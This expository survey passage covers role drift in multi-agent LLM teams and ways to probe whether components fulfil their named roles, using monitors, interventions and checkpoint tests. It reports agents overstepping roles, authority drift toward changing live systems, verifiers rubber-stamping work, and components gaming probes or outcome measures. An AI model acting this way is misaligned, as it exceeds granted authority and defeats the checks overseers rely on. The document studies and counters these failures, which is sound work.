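*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types. The October 2025 version covers 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks. One type, "disobey role specification", means an agent ignores the responsibilities or limits of its role, and may behave like another agent. It accounts for only 1.5% of the failures, while needless repetition of steps accounts for 15.7%. These percentages have changed between versions of the paper, so *Maat* (2026), which describes a system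 that checks work as one agent hands it to the next, leaves out the figures for individual types.

The 1.5% probably understates the problem. A verifier that approves faulty work without checking it has also failed to perform its role, but Cemri and colleagues count this as a failure of verification. Missing, incomplete and incorrect checks make up 17.3% of the failures. Some of those verifiers presumably did perform their role but made mistakes, and the categories don't separate them from the ones that never tried to check.

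A rare type of failure can also be worth fixing. ChatDev, one of the frameworks, imitates a software company, and its chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. Cemri and colleagues revised the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion. This and other prompt changes raised ChatDev's success rate by about nine percentage points.

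Small models seem to leave their roles much more often. In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found overstepping rates of 46.4% and 43.4%. The 1.5% is a share of all failures, so these rates don't contradict it. They then trained the models to keep to their roles, and the rates fell to 8.4% and 0.2%. The task scores rose much less, from 0.677 to 0.691 and from 0.617 to 0.676. Most of the overstepping therefore seems to have done little damage to the final product, or at least little that showed in the score.

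The types of failure also depend on how a team shares information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) gives a separate list for agents that each keep a private record of events. Three of the types that Cemri and colleagues found, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, apply only to agents that share a process and have no counterpart on that list.

### Buyers that start to talk like sellers

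*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents with private information. One agent acted for a customer and the other for a hotel, a car dealer or a supplier. Each had its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three sellers, for 66 configurations, and collected over 2,500 conversations.

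*Echoing* here means that an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. In one conversation, a hotel offered a room for $160, and the customer's agent replied that it had saved the offer and asked whether it could help with anything else. In another, an agent that was supposed to buy battery cells wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them.

| Customer agent | Echoing rate |
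|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all three kinds of deal | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o: cars, hotels, supplies | 58%, 25%, 17% |
| GPT-5, in all three kinds of deal | 2–10% |
| Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters | 11.5%, 9.1% |
| All models without step-by-step reasoning | 37.7% |
| All reasoning models: low, medium, high effort | 32.7%, 32.8%, 32.9% |

The choice of model mattered most, but bigger or more expensive models were not always better. Extra reasoning made almost no difference. Shekkizhar and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it rarely included a check of which side the agent was supposed to represent.

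Most models echoed less when the agents played a doctor and a patient than they did in the deals, perhaps because those two roles are so unequal. The smaller Llama model was an exception, with an echoing rate of 30%.

Better prompts helped some models a little. The most explicit prompt told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of its conversations. The researchers also tried adding a reminder of the agent's identity to its own last message every few turns, but this failed altogether. In the published example, the agent kept talking like the hotel and then copied the reminder into its reply.

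A fixed format that made an agent state its role before writing each message did help, with a rate of 9%. This result makes sense if the role prompt loses influence because it is so far back in the text, since the agent now writes its role immediately before the message. But the researchers could use the format only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The 9% isn't comparable with the averages in the table because it excludes Gemini, which had some of the highest rates.

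### Is the length of the conversation to blame?

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns. This fits the idea that the role prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. However, the deal also closes in the late turns, and several of the published examples occur at that point. When a customer and a clerk both confirm a booking, they use much the same words. Researchers could test whether the cause is length or the closing of the deal by adding ten turns of small talk before the negotiation. If length is the cause, more agents should echo before they reach a deal.

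Customers' agents also echoed more than sellers' agents. The length of the conversation alone doesn't explain this difference, because both sides read the same conversation. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers train language models mainly to help people, so a model playing a customer may slip back into the more familiar helping role. The comparison is uneven, though, because the study used many customer models and only three sellers. Using the same model on both sides would be a fairer test.

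The exact rates depend on which model classifies the conversations. The study used GPT-4o, whose classifications matched those of human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%. The models in the study are at least a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Scoring each message against a role

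Maliha and colleagues' system, Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), checks each message before the rest of the team can read it. It needs only the text, so it also works with models whose weights the designer can't access. The designer gives each role a description, some example messages and a *role contract*, which lists what the agent must and must not do. ATC scores each message in four ways.

A fixed encoder turns the message and its context into a list of numbers, *z*, that represents what the message does. ATC also represents each role as a set of directions in the same space, built from the role's description and examples. The first score, *D*_out, is the squared length of the part of *z* that lies outside the agent's own role. The second, *D*_leak, is the squared length of the part that lies within the other agents' roles.

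The third score, *D*_ling, concerns speech acts, such as asserting, asking or delegating. A classifier estimates how confident it is that the message performs each one, and ATC adds up the figures for those that the role forbids. The fourth, *D*_logic, counts broken contract terms, meaning forbidden things that the agent did and required things that it failed to do. The total is the *role-drift energy*:

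*E* = 1.00 *D*_out + 1.00 *D*_leak + 0.50 *D*_ling + 0.75 *D*_logic.

Suppose a verifier's message has a component of 0.8 in the direction of checking and 0.6 in the direction of planning. The part outside its role has a squared length of 0.36 and lies entirely in the planner's role, so the first two scores are both 0.36. Suppose also that the classifier is 90% sure the message delegates work, which the verifier may not do, and that delegating breaks one contract term. The total is then 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.92. If the 0.6 component were instead in the direction of small talk, which belongs to no role, the second score would be 0.

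In a pilot study, Maliha and colleagues labelled turns as stable or drifted and averaged the scores:

| | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|
| Outside own role | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Within other roles | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Forbidden speech acts | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Broken contract terms | 0.05 | 0.31 |

With the published weights, a stable turn scores 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.035 + 0.0375 = 0.36 on average. A drifted turn scores 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.18 + 0.2325 = 1.47, about four times as much.

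The first two scores had a correlation of 0.76, which Maliha and colleagues take as a sign that drifting agents move towards other roles and not just away from their own. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because any step from checking towards planning raises both scores. Scores from teams of different sizes are also hard to compare. Adding an agent can only enlarge the space of other roles, so it can raise the overlap for a given message but not lower it.

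After scoring a message, ATC computes a target, which is the point within the agent's role that is close to the original message and overlaps little with other roles. A language model then rewrites the message to fit the target and the contract. ATC scores the new version, but the published algorithm releases it regardless of the score.

### Results for the twelve-agent team

Maliha and colleagues' hardest test used twelve agents built on models from at least five families. The best alternative was a fixed workflow that set the order in which the agents communicated.

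| Benchmark | Measure | Fixed workflow | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntCollabBench (office work) | Task score | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| | Role consistency | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| | Role-drift energy | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| MultiAgentBench (varied teamwork) | Task score | 61.5 | 71.1 |
| | Role consistency | 76.1% | 92.8% |
| | Role-drift energy | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Task score | 36.4 | 44.2 |
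| | Role consistency | 74.0% | 91.2% |
| | Role-drift energy | 0.33 | 0.15 |

*Averages over three runs.*

The drop in role-drift energy is weak evidence, because ATC rewrites messages to lower parts of that score. The drop mainly confirms that the rewriting works as designed. These values are also on a different scale from the pilot's, so 0.11 doesn't mean that the team drifted less than it did in the pilot's stable turns.

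Role consistency is the share of turns that an automated judge rates as fitting the role. This measure is more independent, but the judge may be biased towards messages that state the role, as some of the rewritten ones do. The task scores are the best evidence because they don't depend on any measure of roles.

Two other results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its method. When Maliha and colleagues removed the rewriting step, the team scored 69.7 on EntCollabBench tasks, compared with 59.2 for a team with only role prompts. Without rewriting, the two teams' messages should have been the same, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Rewriting every message should also roughly double the number of language model calls, but the average rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 per task.

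*Maat* uses simpler checks. When an agent hands over its work, fixed rules compare that work with the agent's declared role. There is still little public evidence on how well the role check works.

### Broader definitions of drift

ATC's definition of drift is narrow, since it concerns what one agent may do in one message. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols*, use a wider one. They read 500 logs from a team of four GPT-4 agents and identified four types of drift:

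- **Boundary violation:** a reviewer changes the code instead of commenting on it.
- **Redundant work:** the planner and the coder both write a design document.
- **Conflicting decisions:** the planner chooses Python and the coder writes in Java.
- **Futile debate:** agents ask each other for clarification for more than five turns without progress.

Only the first is clearly a departure from a role. Two agents can argue in circles while each does exactly what its prompt describes.

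Their system, RoleFix, makes each agent state its role, what it will deliver and what it needs from the others, then uses rules and a language model to detect drift. Wang and colleagues tested it on 150 tasks in actual runs, not in simulation. The statements alone reduced drifting turns from 18.7 to 12.4 per task and raised the success rate from 52.3% to 61.8%. Adding detection and repair reduced drifting turns to 6.1 per task and raised the success rate to 76.1%. These results all come from one kind of team on one model. If RoleFix's own detector counted the drifting turns, those counts have the same weakness as ATC's energy score.

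*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an "Agent Stability Index" from 0 to 1, including choice of tools, length of replies and how often a person has to step in. An index below 0.75 for three periods in a row counts as drift. Role adherence has a weight of only about 0.08, so if it fell from 1 to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be about 0.92, too high to count as drift. Role adherence is also measured by how closely each agent is tied to particular types of task, so, like the diversity scores for teams, it would not detect that agents had permanently swapped jobs.

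Rath states that all the paper's figures come from 847 simulated workflows. In the simulation, drift lowered task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. This result shows what Rath's assumptions imply, but not how often real teams drift or how much drift lowers their task success.

### Useful departures from a role

Suppose a verifier notices that a plan to upgrade a database has no backup step. It should report the gap, even though planning is someone else's job, and let the planner decide what to do. If it adds the step itself and tells the executor to go ahead, it will later be checking a plan that it partly wrote, and the planner may not know that the plan has changed. A contract can permit the verifier to point out missing steps but not to insert them or assign work.

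A message-level score doesn't measure whether a departure is useful. The verifier's warning concerns planning, so it may overlap with the planner's role even if it saves the database. Only some of ATC's published corrections keep the useful content. When an agent that was only supposed to store information recommended option B because it was cheaper, ATC changed the message to record that option B had the lowest cost. When a verifier began to plan, ATC replaced its message with a promise to check the existing plan, so any good idea in the original was lost. RoleFix handles repeated drift more gently, by passing the work to the agent whose role it fits.

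Maliha and colleagues examined 100 turns in which agents' responsibilities legitimately overlapped. With the normal penalty for overlap, about 6% of the corrections did harm. When the researchers quadrupled the penalty, the share rose to about 18% and the agent team's task score fell.

Echoing isn't always harmful. In one conversation, a dealer asked $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, talking like a salesperson, offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the dealer agreed, which saved the buyer $1,000. In another, the customer's agent welcomed the guest to the hotel only after the booking was complete, too late to affect the price. Shekkizhar and colleagues count both as echoing. They argue that echoing leads to worse terms, but they don't report whether customers whose agents echoed paid more. They also scored only completed deals, so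 their study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail.

Departures from a role are more dangerous when the agent can act on them. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes "authority drift", in which permission to inspect files turns into permission to change a live system as agents delegate work. A verifier's bad suggestion takes the team a few seconds to read, but a verifier that can also make the change may do damage before any other agent has read its message.

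## Testing whether a part does what its name says

A monitor such as ATC can only check messages against a written contract. A *probe*, which is a test of one part's role scored separately from the final answer, needs one too. A name like "decomposer" is too vague, because almost any list of questions could count as decomposing. The designer has to state the role precisely enough that the part can fail the test.

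### Four ways to state a role

A statement can specify the correct output, the information the part may use, the effect its output should have, or the actions it may take. Each of these needs a different test.

| What the statement specifies | Example | Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | "Find" marks every dog and nothing else | Compare outputs with labels | Wrong meanings, including swaps | Right outputs that rest on the wrong information |
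| Permitted information | The reader answers from the passage, not from memory | Swap or remove an input | Use of forbidden information, neglect of required information | Mistakes in handling permitted information |
| Effect of the output | Any controller can reach an object from the camera module's coordinates | Replace the next part, or change an internal state | Private codes between parts | Faults that every neighbour accepts |
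| Permitted acts | The decomposer asks questions but doesn't answer them | Search the outputs for forbidden acts | Overstepping | Poor work within the limits |

Many parts need more than one statement. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the prompt limits the decomposer to providing sub-questions, with no detailed reasoning or solution. A message monitor can check for violations, but a decomposer could obey the prompt and still ask useless questions. The designer could add a statement about the decomposer's effect, for example that anyone who answers all the sub-questions correctly can work out the final answer.

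### Comparing outputs and changing inputs

The most direct test is to compare a part's output with labels, such as the boxes that experts drew for Subramanian and colleagues. The choice of cases matters at least as much as their number. The car's faulty red-light detector goes wrong only when there is a pedestrian and no red light, so it would get a perfect score on a sample of empty roads and red lights. The designer should therefore list the likely wrong meanings and include cases where each would give a different output from the right meaning.

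A summary score can fail to show what kind of fault a model has. Marconato and colleagues describe a measure called *concept collapse*, which is 1 − *p*/*m*, where *m* is the number of true combinations of concepts and *p* is the number of different combinations the model reports. Four combinations occur on the road, and the faulty car reports only "neither" and "red light only", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A car that swaps pedestrians and red lights reports all four, so its collapse is 0, although its detectors are just as wrong.

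A designer can test a part without labels by changing an input, as long as it is clear whether the part's output should change. If the question "How many black dogs are there?" becomes "How many white dogs are there?", find[dogs] should mark the same boxes. If the boxes change, "find" is doing some of the filtering. In the passage swap that Cao and colleagues used on their reader, by contrast, the answer should change.

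Removing an input is easier, but the designer learns less from it. Hiding a message, as Zhang and colleagues did, shows whether the message has any influence, but not whether that influence is the right kind. In Cao and colleagues' pipeline, removing the passages didn't expose the planted answers, because both versions failed without the passages.

### Replacing a neighbouring part

Two parts trained together can learn to exchange outputs that don't mean what their names say. Cao and colleagues suggest that a vision module trained with a controller could stop estimating where objects are and instead output whatever coordinates make the controller succeed.

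Suppose a robot arm's vision module reports every object 10 cm too far to the left, and its controller has learned to reach 10 cm to the right of the reported position. The arm picks up every object. If an engineer replaces the controller with one that learned from true positions, the arm reaches 10 cm too far to the left. If the original controller receives true positions, the arm reaches 10 cm too far to the right, so neither part does what its name says.

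The replacement controller has to come from a separately trained system, because one trained with the same vision module would probably have learned the same correction. Even separately trained systems can learn the same code if something in their data favours it, such as images from a tilted camera.

Replacement is a poor test for faults that are visible in a part's output. If a decomposer writes "What is the population of Nepal?", it has already put an answer, Nepal, in the question. A new solver can use that answer as easily as the old one did, so accuracy does not drop.

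A failure may also just mean that two parts use different formats. This is a particular problem when modules pass each other long lists of numbers, because two networks can encode the same information in different ways. Researchers then train a small layer to connect part of one network to part of another, a method called *model stitching*. But this layer may do some of the work that the tested part should have done. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), training the layer only to produce the right final outputs can make the test too forgiving. Training it to reproduce the internal state at the join can make the test too strict, because that training ignores which features of the state matter to later layers.

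*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control. If the combination works nearly as well with a random first half, the connecting layer and the second half account for most of the performance, and the result is little evidence about the part under test. Modules that exchange coordinates or English don't need a connecting layer, and an engineer who adds one may train away the fault the test should reveal.

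### Interchange interventions

If a role concerns a quantity inside a network, an engineer can change that quantity and check whether the output changes as the role implies. Suppose a network receives three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns their sum. The designer believes that one location in the network holds *x* + *y*. The engineer runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and then on 4, 5 and 6. The engineer then repeats the first run, but replaces the state of that location with its state from the second run. If the designer is right, the output is (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

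Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use these numbers to explain the method, which they call an *interchange intervention*. The numbers illustrate the method well but wouldn't make a good test. Each number in the second run is 3 higher than in the first, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A second run on 2, 5 and 9 separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Result after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Result after copying from 2, 5, 9 |
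|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 10 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies how the language model GPT-2 small adds three numbers and compares hypotheses about which two it adds first.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that give the predicted result. If the predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate quantity, the designer's algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that changes inside the algorithm and the matching changes inside the network have the same effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to partial matches and shows that many other methods, including removing a component, fit the same framework.

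A simpler method is to train a classifier to read *x* + *y* from the location. But the classifier can succeed even if the network never uses that information to produce its output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network in which this happens.

On the car, two swaps would reveal the fault. The engineer takes a run on an empty road and copies in the red-light detector's output from an image with only a pedestrian. Neither image has a red light, so the car should drive on, but it stops. Copying in the pedestrian detector's output from the same image instead should make the car stop, but it drives on. The engineer has to know what is in the images to make these predictions, so the test still needs a few labels.

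### Why a high interchange score can mislead

An average can hide where a hypothesis fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. The network was 99.7% accurate. They tested whether one location in the network held the final answer, and the score was about 0.78.

The location seems to have held little more than C. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so the hypothesis looks right. If the location held exactly C, the swap would always give the predicted result when "A and B" has the same value in both runs, which happens in 10 of 16 cases. In the other 6 cases, it would do so half the time. The expected score would be 10/16 + 3/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the observed score.

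Li and colleagues therefore sort the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always work, then look for what distinguishes the groups. In this case, the groups differed in the value of "A and B", which the original hypothesis left out. As *PLOT* (2026) notes, even a near-perfect score supports the hypothesis only for the pairs that the researchers tested.

A more serious objection applies when the engineer has to search for where the network holds a quantity. The usual method is to learn a linear transformation of the internal state, such as a rotation, after which a few of the numbers should carry the quantity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

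The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. With a flexible transformation, the interchange score was 100% even for language models with random weights. With linear transformations, the score approached 100% only for the fully trained model. To avoid being misled by a high score, an engineer can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is just as high there, it reflects the search rather than the network.

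It is unclear how much a linear search misses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents such a quantity non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. A fixed plan often avoids the problem, because the designer already knows which connection carries the red-light signal and how to read it.

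Swaps can also put a network into states it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

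Grant and colleagues found such unnatural states with three common methods. These states do no harm if the later layers ignore the difference. But an unnatural state can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and that pathway may happen to produce the predicted answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, an extra training term kept the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering the test's accuracy. Grant and colleagues regard this as a first step.

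The software library *reward-lens* (2026) checks a swapped state by measuring its distance from the average natural state, relative to the natural spread, and flags distances above 2. It marks a flagged swap as harmful if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the runs. Before relying on the flag, an engineer should test how often natural states trigger it, because a typical natural state made of 100 Gaussian-distributed numbers is already at a distance of about 10.

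### Does one place do the whole job?

A designer may also want to know whether a function is confined to one part of a network, for instance whether the "logic" expert in a language model does all the logical reasoning. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a method for this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They freeze a trained network and learn a *mask*, which keeps or removes each weight. They train the mask on examples of one function and penalize it for keeping weights, so it should keep only the weights that the function needs. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights. If the function then fails while others still work, the removed weights are specific to that function.

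In one experiment, a network received four two-digit numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and had to return the last two digits of *a* + *b* and of *c* + *d*.

| Weights in use | *a* + *b* correct | *c* + *d* correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those the mask keeps for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% |

*Averages for a feedforward network. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time.*

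The network had learned addition twice, in two largely separate places. An engineer who fixed a fault in one "adder" would leave the other unchanged. The separation was even cleaner in a recurrent network (2% and 100% in the last row).

Another experiment gave networks a single pair of numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them. When the feedforward network had only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation regardless of the instruction. The recurrent network tended to give invalid answers when the instruction was for the other operation, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

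Inverting a mask works only if the two functions share no weights, since removing a shared weight damages both. Csordás and colleagues also avoid drawing conclusions from the amount of sharing alone, because nobody knows how much to expect. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of learning, so it might create a function that the whole network never used. An untrained network would therefore be a useful control here too.

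### When there are no labels

If nobody can label the concepts, a designer can train several models and compare the concepts they predict. Marconato and colleagues explain that when a task has no reasoning shortcuts, all models that fit it perfectly must predict the same concepts. Disagreement between equally accurate models therefore points to concepts that the training task does not determine.

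Suppose ten cars all stop and go correctly. For an image with only a pedestrian, five report "pedestrian" and five report "red light". Averaging the reports gives each label a probability of one half, so the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit. For an empty road, all ten agree and the entropy is 0. The designer can use the entropy to find which images are worth labelling before labelling any.

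A method called *bears* builds such ensembles deliberately. It adds a training term that makes the members more likely to learn different shortcuts. In practice, 5 to 10 members are enough. In experiments, having people start with the most uncertain concepts reduced the number of labels needed. NeSyDM, a newer method, gets similar uncertainty estimates from a single model.

Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may all have learned the same wrong meaning. If training leads to the right meaning and a swap equally often, ten independent models will all agree only about once in 500 tries. But if training leads to the swap 95% of the time, all ten will be wrong together about 60% of the time. In Cao and colleagues' decomposer pipeline, the share of planted answers rose in all three training runs, so comparing those runs for disagreement could easily have missed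 the drift.

### Watching for drift

To detect drift, a designer first needs a baseline. Cao and colleagues' decomposer put answers into 14% of its sub-questions before reinforcement learning began, so the same rate after training would not have been a sign of drift. The baseline can also show that a role prompt is too weak to be worth preserving. Cao and colleagues recommend redesigning the prompt if it doesn't produce clearly better role behaviour than a neutral one.

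The designer should then run the same probes on every *checkpoint*, a copy of the system saved during training. A part can drift quickly, as the decomposer did. With frequent checkpoints, the designer can find the last version in which the part still did its job.

The number of test cases depends on how small a rise the designer wants to detect. Let *p*₀ be the baseline failure rate and *p*₁ the rate that should trigger an alarm. Two conventional requirements are a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to *p*₁ (80% power). The number of independent cases at the baseline, and again at each checkpoint, is then roughly

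*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For a rise from 0.14 to 0.20, this is 7.84 × 0.2804/0.0036, or about 610 cases. Larger rises need far fewer:

| Rise in the failure rate | Cases per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.14 to 0.20 | about 610 |
| 0.14 to 0.25 | about 200 |
| 0.14 to 0.60 | about 14 |

The formula is rough for small samples, so 20 cases would be safer than 14. Either number would be enough to notice what happened to the decomposer by the end of training, but not to notice it early.

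The designer should fix the alarm level before seeing any results. Otherwise the designer can easily explain away each small rise as noise, especially while accuracy is improving. With 610 cases and a baseline rate of 0.14, chance produces a difference of 3.9 percentage points or more, up or down, about 5% of the time. The alarm should therefore go off when the rate reaches about 0.18.

The cases have to be independent. If a decomposer plants an answer in one sub-question, it may well plant one in the next, so three sub-questions from one question provide less information than three from different questions. The simplest solution is to count each question once, as clean or not. The designer can use the same questions at every checkpoint, which is often more efficient, but then has to compare results question by question, and the formula above no longer applies.

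Repeated tests also produce more false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of giving at least one false alarm. Lowering the level to 0.5% per checkpoint keeps that chance at or below 5%, but detecting a rise from 0.14 to 0.20 then takes about 1,040 cases instead of 610.

A similar problem arises within a single checkpoint if the engineer looks at the results as they come in and stops when they seem clear. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that interpretability researchers often work this way but report their scores as if they had fixed the number of tests in advance. He recommends *confidence sequences*, ranges that stay valid however often someone looks. With 738 cases, a standard method that makes no assumption about the failure rate gives a range of ±5 points at 95% confidence, while the simplest confidence sequence gives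 about ±11 points. In Asiaee's experiments, sequences that adapt to the variation in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer cases than the simple ones.

Asiaee also shows how to test suspicious cases more often without distorting the overall rate. If suspicious cases make up 10% of the planned test but the engineer draws them half the time, each one gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the other cases gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

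### What a probe can't find

A probe finds only the drift that someone thought to test for, so Cao and colleagues would have missed any drift in their query generator, which they did not test. Their test for planted answers looks for the answer's name, so a decomposer that asked about "the country whose capital is Kathmandu" would have revealed the answer, Nepal, and still passed. Reading a random sample of outputs at each checkpoint is slow, but it can reveal faults that no one has written a probe for.

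The changed inputs may also be unnatural. A passage that puts Mount Diablo in Nevada contradicts what the reader learned in training, and perhaps other sentences in the same passage, so a reader that normally relies on its sources might reasonably not follow this one. Cao and colleagues justify the swap as a test of what happens when the world changes. Using facts that really have changed would be more natural. For example, the designer could give the reader an old and a new article about who runs a company and check that the answer matches the article.

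A probe also becomes weaker evidence once it is a training target. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks to match a chosen algorithm's results under interchange interventions. This may well produce the intended structure, but a high interchange score afterwards mainly shows that the training succeeded on that kind of swap. Similarly, a decomposer that loses reward for naming the answer could learn to hint at it instead.

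The designer should therefore keep at least one probe out of training, preferably one of a different kind. For the decomposer, this probe could use questions about invented people and places, whose answers nobody can know beforehand. People would read only the sub-questions, without the passages, and try to name the answer. If they often succeed, the decomposer is still revealing answers in its sub-questions, even if its score on the training probe is perfect.

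## Choosing a remedy and weighing its cost

A designer who finds that a part doesn't do what its name says can repair the part or rename it. Repairs can lower accuracy, so it makes sense to check first whether the mismatch does any harm.

### Is the role worth keeping?

A part's name reflects the designer's guess, made before training, about how to divide a task. Training may produce a better division, and forcing the parts to keep the original roles can reduce accuracy. In the decomposer pipeline of Cao and colleagues, Role Anchor lowered accuracy by 25 points.

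Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) of Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, favour meaningful parts but acknowledge that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure. In both image recognition and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced earlier, more structured ones. One reader suggested in a comment on Ought's post that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome than to improve complicated modular processes.

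The case for keeping roles depends on what happens after training. A reader that answers from memory does well while its memory matches the documents, but the documents may change. Cao and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much change would justify the anchor. In the reader pipeline, it cost 6.7 points of accuracy on ordinary questions but raised the share of altered passages that the reader followed by 28.0 points. Suppose altered passages stand in for facts that have changed, and let *q* be the share of questions about such facts. The anchor pays off when

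28.0*q* > 6.7(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 19%. This estimate favours the anchor, because the test always supplies a relevant passage. If the search found one for only half the changed facts, and neither reader could answer the rest, the threshold would rise to about 32%.

Reuse is another reason to keep each part to its named role. A second reader of the post gives the example of a robot arm built from a general vision network and a general action network, which exchange descriptions of objects. Many robots could share the vision network, which spreads the cost of training it, but only if its output describes the objects and isn't a code that only one controller can use. Similarly, a decomposer that keeps to its role can send questions to several cheap solvers at once, and a person can check each step.

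Sometimes there is no way to test the whole system before using it. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. They had no earlier launches of the same telescope to learn from.

### When a wrong name may be harmless

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, learns without anyone programming the rules into its model. It has three networks. The "representation" network turns the board into an internal state. The "dynamics" network takes a state and a move and produces the next state. The "prediction" network estimates how good a state is and which moves are promising. The program can look several moves ahead by applying the dynamics network repeatedly.

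Training adjusts all three networks together so that their combined predictions lead to good moves. It doesn't require the internal state to describe the board. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore warn against reading the dynamics network as a model of the world, even though its name suggests that it predicts what will happen on the board.

Suppose a similar program learns to find the exit of a maze whose rooms have coloured walls. The colours don't affect the reward, so the dynamics network can give rooms that differ only in colour the same internal state. This does no harm while the program only looks for the exit. If the designer later rewards the program for visiting red rooms, or uses the dynamics network to draw the next room, the program needs the colour information missing from its internal state.

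Whether a mismatch matters depends on how people use the part. A designer can list every use of its output outside the system as trained: people may read it, other systems may reuse it, new parts may receive it, or the system may run in conditions that training didn't cover. If the list is empty, the designer can leave the part alone and give it a more neutral name. Otherwise, the designer should test the part in those uses and repair it if the expected harm from the mismatch is greater than the accuracy lost by repairing it.

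For MuZero playing chess, the list is probably empty. For the car, it includes the engineer who reads the reason for a stop and the emergency rule that reuses the pedestrian detector. A decomposer that always works with the same solver on the same kind of question may not need a repair. It may also be able to answer the questions without the solver, which the designer should check.

### Supervising steps

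If a part's role matters, the designer can score each part's work directly instead of scoring only the result. Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for doing this. For some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcome arrives too late to train on. A sufficiently capable system that learns from outcomes may also find ways to raise the measured outcome without achieving what people wanted.

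Suppose someone wants to find out whether to take iron supplements. They clarify the question, search for studies, reject those that are irrelevant or badly designed, and summarise the rest. An expert can judge whether a study was a randomised trial without knowing whether iron will help this person. Each step can therefore have its own examples and feedback.

This approach needs a task that people know how to divide, and enough people or reliable models to judge the steps. Sometimes a few labels help a lot. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) classify each new input by its similarity to labelled examples. With one labelled example per concept, they raised the concept score of DeepProbLog from 4% to 96% on a task with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric shapes.

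### MONA: no credit for what later steps do

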